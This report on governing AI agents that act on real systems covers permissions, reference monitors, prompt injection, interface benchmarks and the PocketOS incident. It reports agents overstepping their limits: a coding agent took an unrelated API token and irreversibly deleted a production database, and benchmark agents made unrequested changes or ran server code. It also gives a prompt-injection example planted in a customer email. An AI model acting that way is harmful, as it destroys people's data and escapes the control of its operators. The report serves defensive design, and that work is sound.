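# Execution governance for AI agents that act on real computers and business systems

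## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in software, such as filling in a web form, editing a spreadsheet on a desktop, sending a request to a payment service or running commands on a server. An answer-only chatbot produces text or media, which a person reads and may act on. Both can use the same language model, but in an agent the model's output goes to a program that carries it out.

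A chatbot's mistake misinforms someone, while an agent's mistake has an effect, which is a change outside the agent, such as a deleted file or a sent payment. Some effects cannot be undone. Execution governance is the set of arrangements for deciding whether an agent may take an action, letting approved actions through, and recording what happened. Much of its vocabulary comes from the computer security of the 1970s, when engineers had to let many people share one machine without trusting them all equally.

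### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a €140 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund. If the shop uses a chatbot, the chatbot drafts an apology and proposes a refund. A support clerk reads the draft, opens the order, checks that the customer paid €140 and hasn't already been refunded, presses the refund button in the payment system and sends the reply. If the shop uses an agent instead, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, instructs the payment service to return €140 and writes to the customer, without any employee being involved.

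The agent has saved the clerk ten minutes, but the shop has lost a check, a delay, an identity and a signature, all of which the clerk provided without anyone having specified them. She had to open the order to pay the refund, so she would have caught a draft that promised €1,400. The draft waited in a queue until she reached it, which left time for a second email saying the customer had written to the wrong shop, and limited how many refunds could go wrong in an hour. She was logged in under her own name. When she pressed the button, she committed the shop to the payment, so a manager who wondered about it three months later had somebody to ask.

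*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommends part of this under the name "separation of privilege." A lock should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception can open it. The shop with the chatbot had two keys by luck, because the chatbot could write but could not make payments.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper on a control system of the same name, lists refunds first among the things agents already do in production. The payment systems involved assume that somebody authorizes each transaction, and historically that was a person. Fatmi describes an agent as combining proposing and executing in one step, faster than any reviewer can follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides the process further, into a model's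 output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. The chatbot produced an output and left the rest to the clerk, while the agent went through all three stages. It may have done so within a second, which is why people so easily treat the stages as one event.

### Four ways to act, and what each one shows

Another program could take over the clerk's check, but only if it can tell what the agent is about to do. That depends on the interface through which the agent acts. The interface also affects how well the agent works, but control depends on how much of the action the program can determine from the agent's request.

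In the designs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to developers, the model requests an action, such as moving a mouse, and the developer's own application carries it out and sends back the result. The developer can therefore add a check before the application carries out a request.

**Browser.** The agent typically receives a screenshot of a web page and returns an action. In an example from Google's developer guide *Computer use*, the action is a click at x = 450, y = 120, on a grid that runs to 1,000 in each direction whatever the size of the screen. A checker can tell almost nothing from the coordinates alone. But the program that drives the browser has the page's address and can look up which button is at that point, so a checker with access to the browser can turn "click at 450, 120" into "click *Refund* on the order page". Google's newer models also attach a stated intent to each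 action ("Click the search box to type the destination") and may attach a safety decision: allowed, needs confirmation, or blocked. Both are useful, but the model writes the stated intent itself, so a checker that relies on it is back to trusting the model.

**Desktop.** The agent works on a whole screen and any program on it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has seventeen operations, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking and typing. In one of its examples, a left click at (512, 742) is a step in opening a web browser. The same click could confirm a payment if a different window were in front, and a log of clicks would look identical. To tell the two apart, a checker has to interpret the screen independently, perhaps with a second model. The model can also return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one batch can finish a multistep action, Anthropic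 warns developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs.

A checker can still be strict about clicks when the task is narrow enough. OpenAI publishes a sample in which the model has to reveal the pickup details on a fictional parcel page. The program driving the browser accepts only screenshots and a left click on the control that reveals those details, so it doesn't have to interpret arbitrary clicks. It also inspects the page before it reports success. A shop whose agent handles forty kinds of request can't restrict clicks so easily.

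Agents may be moving from individual clicks to scripts. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script to operate the browser or desktop instead of returning clicks one at a time. A script that names the button it presses is easier to read than a pair of coordinates. But a script can also contain loops and conditions, so approving one could mean approving one refund or three hundred, depending on what the script finds when it runs.

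An **application programming interface (API)** is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, each with named fields. The agent receives a list of the available requests and returns a filled-in one, such as `refund(order="8841", amount=140, currency="EUR")`. This is the easiest case for a checker, because ordinary code can compare the amount with the order total and the order number with the customer, without interpreting pictures. Two difficulties remain. First, requests for the same action can be worded differently. Fatmi gives the example of one request to "deploy" a service called payments to "prod" and another to "release" it to "production". A naive rule would treat these as unrelated, so Fatmi proposes translating every request into a single standard form before applying any rules. Second, the fields describe only the request, and the tool that carries it out may have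 side effects that no field mentions.

**Terminal and operating system.** A terminal accepts typed commands, and a program called a shell interprets them. The agent receives text, such as printed output, error messages, a numeric exit code or a list of changed lines in a file, and it responds with a command, which can be nearly anything. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, notes that an agent can use this one channel to edit files, install software, launch processes and log in to remote machines, and for that reason counts respect for permissions and control of side effects as part of an agent's competence. A checker has the exact command, which is more information than a click provides, but the command may not reveal its effect. For example, `python3 close_tickets.py` could close tickets or refund every order in the database. To find out, the checker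 would have to read the file, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. Checks at this interface therefore often rely on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, whatever command it types.

### Authorization, release and audit

The clerk did three jobs at once. An agent's operator has to assign each of them somewhere.

*Authorization* is the decision that a given agent may take a given kind of action on a given resource. In the refund example, the support agent might be authorized to refund orders from this shop, up to €200, within thirty days of delivery. Somebody makes that decision before any particular customer writes in. The clerk was authorized by being given the job and a login.

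*Release* is the step that lets one specific proposed action take effect, such as refunding €140 on order 8841 now. The clerk released that refund when she pressed the button. Here the word does not mean publishing a model, nor does it mean disclosing information, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder use it in the older literature.

An *audit record* is stored evidence of who asked for an action, what the rules allowed and what took effect. For the refund, it should hold the customer's message, the rule that covered it, the request as the agent sent it and the confirmation from the payment service. It should also identify the agent. If the agent pays with the shop's general payment key, the payment service will record that the shop made a refund, but not which agent made it. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the "unit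 of accountability". Unlike the clerk, an agent using a shared key is not a principal in this sense.

Authorization and release diverge more often than the refund example suggests. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) lists them as separate requirements for a secure computer: a mechanism that represents what each user may do, and controlled execution, which keeps the running program within those permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly distinguish, for agents, access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from "action control", which governs what it infers, which tools it uses and what it does with them. Fatmi uses "authorization" for the decision about each individual action, so authorization at execution time in that paper is mostly what this report calls release.

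The *execution boundary* is the last point at which a control can still refuse a proposed action before it has an effect. For the refund, that is the moment before the payment service accepts the request. Afterwards, the shop can only ask the customer for the money back. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. In practice, it applies to credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission, and to their scope, which is the list of operations and resources each one permits. A support agent's key might allow refunds to the original card and nothing else. The agent could still issue a wrong refund, but it could not use that key to transfer the money to a stranger's bank account. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend least privilege mainly because it limits the damage that an accident or error can do.

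### Checking every action

A control at the execution boundary is of little use if there is a way around it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since.

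Agents make the principle harder to satisfy, because one agent often has several interfaces. Suppose the shop checks refund requests made through the API, but the agent also has the payment dashboard open in a browser. If the API rejects a refund, the agent can issue it from the dashboard instead. It may do this without any intent to evade the check, since people usually want an agent to try another route after a failure.

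The mechanism that would do the checking has a name from the same period. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reporting for a panel that advised the US Air Force on shared computers, described a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user or program may do. An implementation has to meet three requirements:

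1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it every time, without exception.
3. It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The third is the one people forget, and it disqualified most of the machines of the day. Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large for anyone to establish that it always checked correctly. By that standard a language model cannot be the monitor of its own actions, since nobody can analyse all of its behaviour in advance. (A rule book that covers every refund, file and web form might not stay small for long either.)

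The 1972 reference monitor was designed to stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson observes that the controls of the time existed to contain accidents. An ordinary agent looks more like an accident risk than a malicious user, and if so, a reference monitor is more control than the risk calls for.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. The customer's email might end with a line saying that this account has prior approval for a €900 refund to a different card. A clerk would find that odd, but a model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text in the same input and may act on either. If it acts on the line in the email, someone outside the company is controlling a program that holds the company's credentials. Anthropic tells developers that its model will in some circumstances follow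 commands it finds in web pages or images, even against the user's instructions. It has trained the model to resist and runs classifiers, which are separate detection programs, on the screen content the model receives, but it still advises developers to isolate the model from sensitive data and to have a person confirm steps such as financial transactions. OpenAI states the right rule, that text on a page cannot grant permission, but the rule still has to be enforced.

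### Where the control should sit

This leads easily to the general claim that control over an agent's actions belongs in the infrastructure around the model and cannot be left to the model's judgment. Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs and so has a commercial interest in the question, makes an unusually strong version of this argument.

Fatmi's argument starts from the premise that "inference produces information, whereas execution produces consequences." A reader can ignore or correct information, but an executed refund has already changed the state of the world. The reasoning that leads a model to propose an action is also opaque and varies from run to run, so a system should treat the proposal as untrusted. Better training, stricter prompts and output filters can make bad proposals rarer, but they all work before the proposal leaves the model, so they cannot stop one that has reached a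 system that will carry it out. The other usual controls also leave this gap, according to Fatmi. Identity systems determine who may act but not whether a particular action should go ahead, and logs record actions only afterwards. Every proposed action must therefore pass a separate check before it can execute.

In Fatmi's notation, the decision is a function B(A, P, S), where A is the proposed action in standard form, P is the set of policies and S is the current state of the system. The function returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, and the action executes if and only if the result is PERMIT. For the refund, A is €140 on order 8841, P is the shop's refund rules, and S includes how much the agent has paid out today. DEFER means that the action waits, typically for a person. That person's approval becomes part of S and the function runs again, so approval alone does not trigger the payment. If the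 checker crashes, times out or lacks information, the refund does not happen. Because the same inputs always give the same answer, an auditor can rerun a past decision, which nobody can reliably do with a model's reasoning.

Fatmi's measurements support a smaller claim than this. On a single Apple M1 workstation, a decision took 2.24 milliseconds at the median and 9.61 at the 95th percentile, so a software check need not cause the delays that a clerk did. In the bypass tests, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got through without a permit. But Fatmi had built the tool to reject requests that lacked one, and the design's guarantees assume that real tools will do the same. The reported coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation also fits poorly with the word "non-bypassable". Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit. The paper attributes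 the shortfall from 1 to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, but taken literally, the definition means that about seven attempts in 10,000 ran unapproved.

The rival view is that a careful enough model needs few other controls. None of the vendors fully holds this view; OpenAI, for instance, tells developers to put controls in the application and the environment "as well as in the model's instructions". But the view has more merit than this suggests, because the clerk's most valuable contribution was noticing when something looked wrong. Fatmi explicitly excludes from the design any check on whether the intent behind an action is correct. A €140 refund to a customer who never bought a grinder, on an order that looks valid, gets a PERMIT. Rules tight enough to stop it would also stop many honest refunds and send them to a person, whose time the shop was trying to save. When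 an agent clicks on a screen, the model may be the only component with any information about the purpose of the click.

Saltzer and Schroeder grant that in some applications an "externally administered code of ethics" protects information well enough without help from the computer, and they describe their own principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A well-trained model could be seen as a worker with such a code, and businesses don't expect clerks to be perfect. In a shop that pays 50,000 refunds a month, a model that gets one in 10,000 wrong makes about five mistakes a month, and a tired clerk might make more.

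That calculation assumes the mistakes are random. An attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again to the same model at every business that uses it. The seriousness of this risk depends on how often attackers find such wordings and how much harm they can do with the agent's credentials.

Some real incidents can help separate the two views. An incident supports Fatmi's claim if the model's judgment failed and a rule that someone could plausibly have written beforehand would have stopped the action at the execution boundary. It supports the rival view if the action fell within every reasonable permission and only better judgment would have prevented it. In many incidents, the agent held a credential far broader than its task needed and also used it carelessly, so either remedy would have worked. Such an incident alone doesn't show which problem the operator should have fixed first.

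## One set of business tasks done by browser, tool catalogue and terminal

An agent's actions are easier to check when it uses an API with named fields than when it uses a terminal, but operators also need the agent to finish its work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares how much work agents finish through different interfaces. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments. They gave the same 729 tasks to an agent with a web browser, one with a fixed catalogue of tools and one with only a terminal. The catalogue is the easiest of the three to restrict and inspect, but the agent using it finished about half as many tasks as the others.

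### Set-up and results

The tasks ran on isolated copies of three business systems: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab, where programmers store and review code, and 207 on ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and staff records. A task might be to order a laptop, filter a list of incidents or create an invoice for a new customer. The agent received the goal in words, without a link to the right page or record. When it finished, a program checked whether the requested record existed or the answer was correct.

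The browser agent used Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. The catalogue agent used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for publishing a service's tools, each with a name, a description and typed arguments. The researchers used popular open-source MCP servers without modifying them, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The terminal agent had a shell, a place to keep files and login details for each system's API. All three agents ran on the same model in each comparison.

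| Model | Catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the catalogue agent completed 39.2% of tasks at an average model cost of $0.58 per task, the browser agent 79.9% at $3.97, and the terminal agent 78.7% at $1.22. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.48 per completed task for the catalogue, $1.55 for the terminal and $4.97 for the browser, so the catalogue's price advantage over the terminal nearly disappears.

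For three of the four models, the browser and the terminal scored within about a point of each other, so the terminal's advantage is mostly that it costs less. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared command-line and screen-based agents on phones. Every command-line agent beat every screen-based one and needed about half as many steps, but the 45 tasks were chosen to favour the command line.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so the success rates are out of date. The comparison between interfaces should stay valid for longer, partly because even a better model can't call a tool that nobody has written. The terminal agent beat the catalogue agent by between 34.7 and 40.4 points with all four models, and the terminal also came first with two much smaller open-weight models.

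None of the three agents was reliable enough to run unsupervised. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types, each with ten variants. With Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed all ten variants for 48.4% of the types, the terminal agent for 40.6%, and the catalogue agent for none.

### Ordering an iPad

One of the ServiceNow tasks was to order an iPad Pro from the company's internal shop.

The catalogue agent found the iPad in the list of items but had no tool for placing an order. Its eleven tools for the shop could list items, edit them and move them between categories. The agent created a support ticket instead and failed the task.

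The browser agent reached the right page, which has another web page nested inside it, but got lost among the nested parts. After a long and expensive series of steps, it still had not placed the order. This failure was unusual for the browser agent, which succeeded on 90.6% of the 90 hardware-ordering tasks, averaged over the four models. The terminal agent succeeded on 96.1% and the catalogue agent on none.

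The terminal agent also began badly, making quoting mistakes in the text of its request and calling API addresses that did not exist. It fixed the quoting by writing the order to a temporary file, then tried other addresses until one worked. The order went through for about a tenth of what the browser agent had spent.

This persistence is useful, but each guess was a request to a live system. The agent can also guess wrong and receive no error. In a similar task, a terminal agent with access to ServiceNow's documentation had to order a laptop with certain software. It followed the documented steps, adding the item to a cart and then checking out, and got a valid request number for a laptop without the software. A rule allowing the agent to order laptops would have let this order through, and a log of requests would have shown a success. Without the documentation, the agent found a simpler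 address, `order_now`, that accepts the item and its options together, and got the order right.

### What there is to restrict

*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) makes the security case for typed tools over the command-line interface (CLI). With a catalogue, an operator can grant each tool to each user separately, keep credentials on the tool server where the model never sees them, and log every call by name. The agent can do only as much damage as the exposed tools allow. According to the paper, a shell gives all-or-nothing access, lets the agent read credentials, and leaves a command history that makes a poor audit record. Malik and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, recommend the command line for a developer's own machine and MCP for anything that crosses a trust boundary.

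They argue for this conclusion without testing it in an experiment, and they assume that the shell is unrestricted. In their database example, the shell command logs in as an administrator, while the typed tool runs a read-only query with a hidden credential. Much of the difference comes from the login, since a shell command that used a read-only database account couldn't delete a table either.

Bechard and colleagues draw the same distinction, and call the credential, rather than the command line, "the meaningful control point". The terminal agent could run almost any program, but they found that in its work on ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of its tool calls used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to call ServiceNow's API. A list of permitted commands would achieve little here, because allowing `curl` gives the agent access to the entire API, and if `curl` is forbidden,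 the agent will write a short script that sends the same requests.

The 97.3% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The agent's instructions told it to call the API with `curl` and gave examples, so the figure partly reflects how well it followed instructions. Also, nobody in the test was trying to mislead the agent. Even access to one API is a broad permission when that API can order equipment, create users and change records throughout the company.

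Bechard and colleagues propose putting the limits around the terminal instead. The agent would run in a container without special privileges and with network access only to the business system. A separate program, called a proxy, would hold the login details, add them to outgoing requests, and filter and log those requests. The proxy would also help with scripts, because it would receive a separate request for each record a script tried to change. The researchers did not build this setup. In their tests, the login details were in environment variables, which any command in the shell can read.

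Some experimental evidence supports treating the credential as the control point. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 runs in which coding agents had both GitHub's official MCP server and a shell. Only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively, while another six used only shell commands. Some runs used neither and queried GitHub's web API directly. Instructing the agents to use the assigned interface made little difference. In the main experiment, the researchers removed the shell's GitHub credentials from the MCP runs. A few agents still ran shell commands, but they could no longer reach the private repository that way.

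Bechard and colleagues saw a similar disregard for instructions when they gave one agent both a terminal and a browser. The agent was told to prefer the terminal for work on records, but with Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, 82% of its calls went to the browser. Operators may still want to offer both, because with Opus 4.6 the combined agent had a higher overall success rate (81.4%) than any of the three original agents. An operator who does so has to control access through both and can't rely on a prompt to keep the agent from using either.

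### Changes nobody asked for

The success rates are a poor measure of harm, because the checks tested only for the requested result. An agent that created two records when the task asked for one could still pass. According to Bin and colleagues, evaluations of terminal agents commonly concentrate on final outcomes and cover governance unevenly. Bechard and colleagues therefore reviewed 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 catalogue runs, examining every request that would have changed something.

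The terminal agent attempted changes on 73.0% of tasks and the catalogue agent on 47.4%. Many of the terminal agent's attempts were retries, and the business systems refused 31% of them, against 2% for the catalogue agent. To find unintended changes, the researchers used two groups of tasks where any extra change was easy to recognise:

- **Duplicates.** On 200 ServiceNow runs that each asked for one new record, the terminal agent created a second one twice. The catalogue agent never did, but it completed only 2% of those tasks, so its clean record means little.
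- **Changes during a lookup.** When the task asked only for information, the terminal agent sent a request to change something in 9 of 465 runs and the catalogue agent in 2 of 466. In one GitLab task, which asked only for the token that gives access to a private news feed, agents on three of the four models tried to replace the token. Had they succeeded, anyone using the old one would have lost access.

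Bechard and colleagues call such changes rare, which is fair for a benchmark, but at the same rate, a company whose terminal agent handled 10,000 lookups a month would see nearly 200 a month.

This audit excludes the browser agent. Its traces record a click that submits a form the same way as a click that opens a menu, so the researchers could not count the agent's changes. The browser had the highest success rate under Opus 4.6 but left the least usable record.

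One of the catalogue's 83 ServiceNow tools, `create_script_include`, stores code on the ServiceNow server. On 12 tasks, the catalogue agent needed data that no other tool could reach, so it used this one to write code that ran on the server with all the permissions of its login. The same catalogue prevented an agent from ordering an iPad, because its limits came from gaps in what volunteers had written and nobody had chosen them as a security policy.

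Bechard and colleagues conclude that the narrow interface redirected the action into a form that is harder to audit. That is true of this catalogue, but it doesn't show that catalogues are useless for control. The researchers deliberately left the tool lists unchanged. An administrator applying least privilege could have read the 83 tool names in a few minutes and removed that tool, whereas nobody can review everything a shell can do.

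The researchers note that they ran no adversarial tasks, so the results don't cover prompt injection. Every task took place in one session on one system, without human oversight, and most needed only a few API calls. The audit covered the requests that agents sent but did not compare the full state of each system before and after. The researchers expect side effects to matter more in systems where one change triggers others. They present the results as evidence about capability and cost, and say that these do not establish that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on production systems.

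### Seven general tools, and a single one

The catalogue's failures on ServiceNow came largely from missing or rigid tools, so they don't show that an interface has to be weak to be controllable. For 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue lacked a necessary tool. When Bechard and colleagues kept only the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do, the catalogue agent's success rate with Opus 4.6 rose from 39.2% to 60.0%, compared with 78.8% for the terminal agent. Much of the remaining gap came from tools that were too rigid. A tool for creating an incident might accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the API behind it accepts, so an agent that needs one of the others can't set it.

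ERPNext's catalogue had only seven tools, but they were general ones, including tools to create, update and retrieve documents of any type. The catalogue agent trailed the terminal agent by 7 to 12 points on all four models, compared with 58 to 64 points on ServiceNow, which had 83 tools. On the 126 tasks that involved creating ERPNext records, all three agents scored about 64%.

The ERPNext catalogue also had no tool for deleting anything, which ruled out ten tasks, about 5% of the total. These count as failures in the benchmark, but a company that didn't want its agent deleting suppliers would see them as the control working.

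The researchers then replaced the catalogue with a single tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`. The agent fills in the kind of request, the address, the content and any search terms, and the software around the model adds the login details and sends the request. This agent had no shell and no files. It completed 79.2% of the tasks at $0.25 each with Opus 4.6, and 73.5% at $0.15 each with Sonnet 4.6. Both success rates are level with the terminal agent's, at about a fifth to a quarter of the cost.

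This is strong evidence that an agent's tools can be easy to control without being weak. The single tool could do nearly everything the terminal did on these tasks, yet every action uses the same four fields, and the model never handles the credential. A checker could refuse all deletions by reading the first field. The terminal still has practical advantages, such as storing large results in files and changing many records with one script, but these tasks hardly tested them. However, Bechard and colleagues tested the single tool only for capability and put no rules on it.

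Later comparisons also find that structured tools do not consistently lower scores. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models identical operations as typed tools and as text commands in a simulated household, a web shop and a science laboratory. Models scored higher with commands in ten of the eighteen pairings of model and environment, and with tools in the other eight. The gap could be large. In the household, the mid-sized Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands, but it did better with tools in the shop. The commands came from a fixed list, so an operator who prefers text commands can restrict them too.

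Alier Forment and colleagues found no clear cost advantage for either MCP or the command line. Across thirteen matched pairs, agents used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens with MCP as with the command line. Each interface failed in 3 of 19 runs. The software that connected the model to its tools had a larger effect on cost, with the most expensive option costing twenty times as much as the cheapest.

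Structured tools may also make agents more reliable. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had agents fix software bugs, first with only a shell and then with a shell plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Overall success hardly changed, but the agents repeated their successes more often. For the weakest of the three models, the chance of solving a problem in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The agents kept the shell throughout, so the experiment shows a benefit from adding structured tools but doesn't measure how much removing the shell would hurt performance.

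Rules get harder to write as an interface becomes more general. With a narrow catalogue, the list of tools is much of the policy, because an agent without a delete tool has no obvious way to delete anything. Permission to use `api_call` barely narrows what the agent can do, so the policy has to specify addresses and fields. The same kind of request can open a support ticket at one address and install code on the server at another. Someone has to list what each address does and update the list as the vendor changes the API.

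## A coding agent deletes a company's production database

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Much like the terminal agents in the ServiceNow tests, the agent had a shell, `curl` and a credential it could read, but this data belonged to businesses with customers coming in the next morning.

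PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a hosting company called Railway stored the database. Secondary accounts often get these details wrong. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Cursor Railway's own editor. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor, and *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. Neither first-hand account supports these claims. Crane gave his side on X the day after the deletion, before he knew whether he would get the data back, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix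 that*.

### From a staging task to the production data

The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test copy of its system. It ran into a credential mismatch, apparently a login that part of the system rejected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway attaches to a service.

Deleting a volume requires permission, so the agent searched for a credential. It found an API token for Railway in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token in a `curl` command that sent Railway's API a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, with a volume's ID. The API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data.

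The agent's reason for choosing that volume is less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether staging and production shared the ID. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* uses "volume instance" for a volume in one environment. The agent's request named the volume itself, so a single ID may have covered both environments.

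Crane presents the agent's reply as a written confession, but Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model explaining an earlier action composes a plausible explanation from the conversation, which may have little to do with what produced the action. The confession also overstates the agent's disobedience. One of the rules it admits to breaking prohibits destructive `git` commands, which affect a code repository, but the agent deleted a Railway volume. Railway could confirm the request, the token and the deletion from its own systems, but not the agent's reasons.

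The volume's backups disappeared from view along with the volume, so Crane restored the latest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. The companies were Crane's customers, and he spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What could have stopped it

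The simplest control would have been to keep the token away from the agent, which could then have planned the deletion but not carried it out. PocketOS could have stored the token on another machine or run the agent in a sandbox that hid the file. This protects against every misuse of the token, including unforeseen ones. Keeping credentials from the agent is harder when it has legitimate work to do on Railway. Railway recommends that a coding agent on a user's machine sign in through its command-line program, which saves the login session on that machine, where the agent may be able to read it.

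Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower credential. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively "root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, although the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

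Both are partly right. According to Railway's developer documentation, *Public API*, a token can be limited to one environment, such as staging, but none of the three types can be limited to particular operations. A staging token would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane was managing the live service's web addresses, the narrowest token that would work was a production token, and nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token couldn't delete production's volume.

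Akamai's API also deletes volumes irreversibly, but only for a credential with the `volumes:read_write` permission, according to *Delete a volume*. A token made only for web addresses would not be able to delete one. Railway's customers had asked for similar limits. In the thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun wanted a read-only token, and another customer wanted one for use with AI agents.

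PocketOS had separated staging from production, but an account-wide token works in both. If the company had kept production in a different Railway account, and that account's token on a different machine, the agent's wrong guess would have produced an error message.

The next opportunity to stop the deletion was at the execution boundary, when the request reached Railway. Crane wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent can do that too. A text message to Crane's phone might have worked if he had read it carefully.

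Railway already had a better control in its dashboard, where it waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer had deleted. When a customer deleted a volume through the API, Railway erased the data immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had made much the same mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database with two conflicting volumes and a customer who deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete`. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the safeguard.

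This earlier case helps show where the control should sit, which the PocketOS incident alone can't establish. The customer who posted on 13 April wrote "I deleted the wrong one" and mentioned no agent. Better model training would apparently not have helped that customer, whereas a delay on API deletions would have saved both databases.

Crane also complains that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Railway's *Backups* lists this limitation in one line, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". A customer, tlonny, had raised the problem long before the incident in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the production one by accident. Another user recommended an off-site copy, which would also have protected PocketOS, as long as the agent couldn't find the key to it.

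### How the data came back

Railway restored the database on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, so very little of the wait was technical work. Abdelwahab says the customer got all the data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

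Two kinds of backup might have made this possible. Railway keeps "disaster backups" off-site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups *look* unavailable, which implies they still existed. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy Railway used.

Other customers can't count on the same help. The employee who answered the customer on 13 April didn't mention disaster backups. In *Database Recovery*, another customer, persone950, asked for an emergency restoration and received an automated reply that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, which may be part of why Crane got help.

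Railway then changed the API so that volumes deleted through it also remain recoverable for 48 hours, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well. In document8n's forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said that it was separating backups from volumes so that deleting one couldn't delete the other.

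Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token, but Railway's ordinary tokens still don't limit which operations their holder can perform. Apps that sign in through OAuth, a system in which the user grants access on a consent screen, can get viewer, member or admin access, which expires after an hour unless the app renews it. "Guardrails", a word in Abdelwahab's title, is also the name of a Railway feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other staff. At the time, its two policies covered only the exposure of services to the public internet and would not have stopped the deletion.

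Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server because its tools are predefined, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, since an agent limited to a fixed list of tools can still do whatever the most powerful one allows. The ServiceNow catalogue was also predefined, and one of its tools could install code on the server.

### Whose fault it was

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and puts off discussing the model's responsibility. Against Cursor, he argues that the company advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that he was using the setup vendors recommend, an expensive model with explicit safety rules. The agent deleted the data anyway. He concludes from this loss that a system prompt can only advise a model, so enforcement has to happen in the API and the token system. Fatmi takes a similar position.
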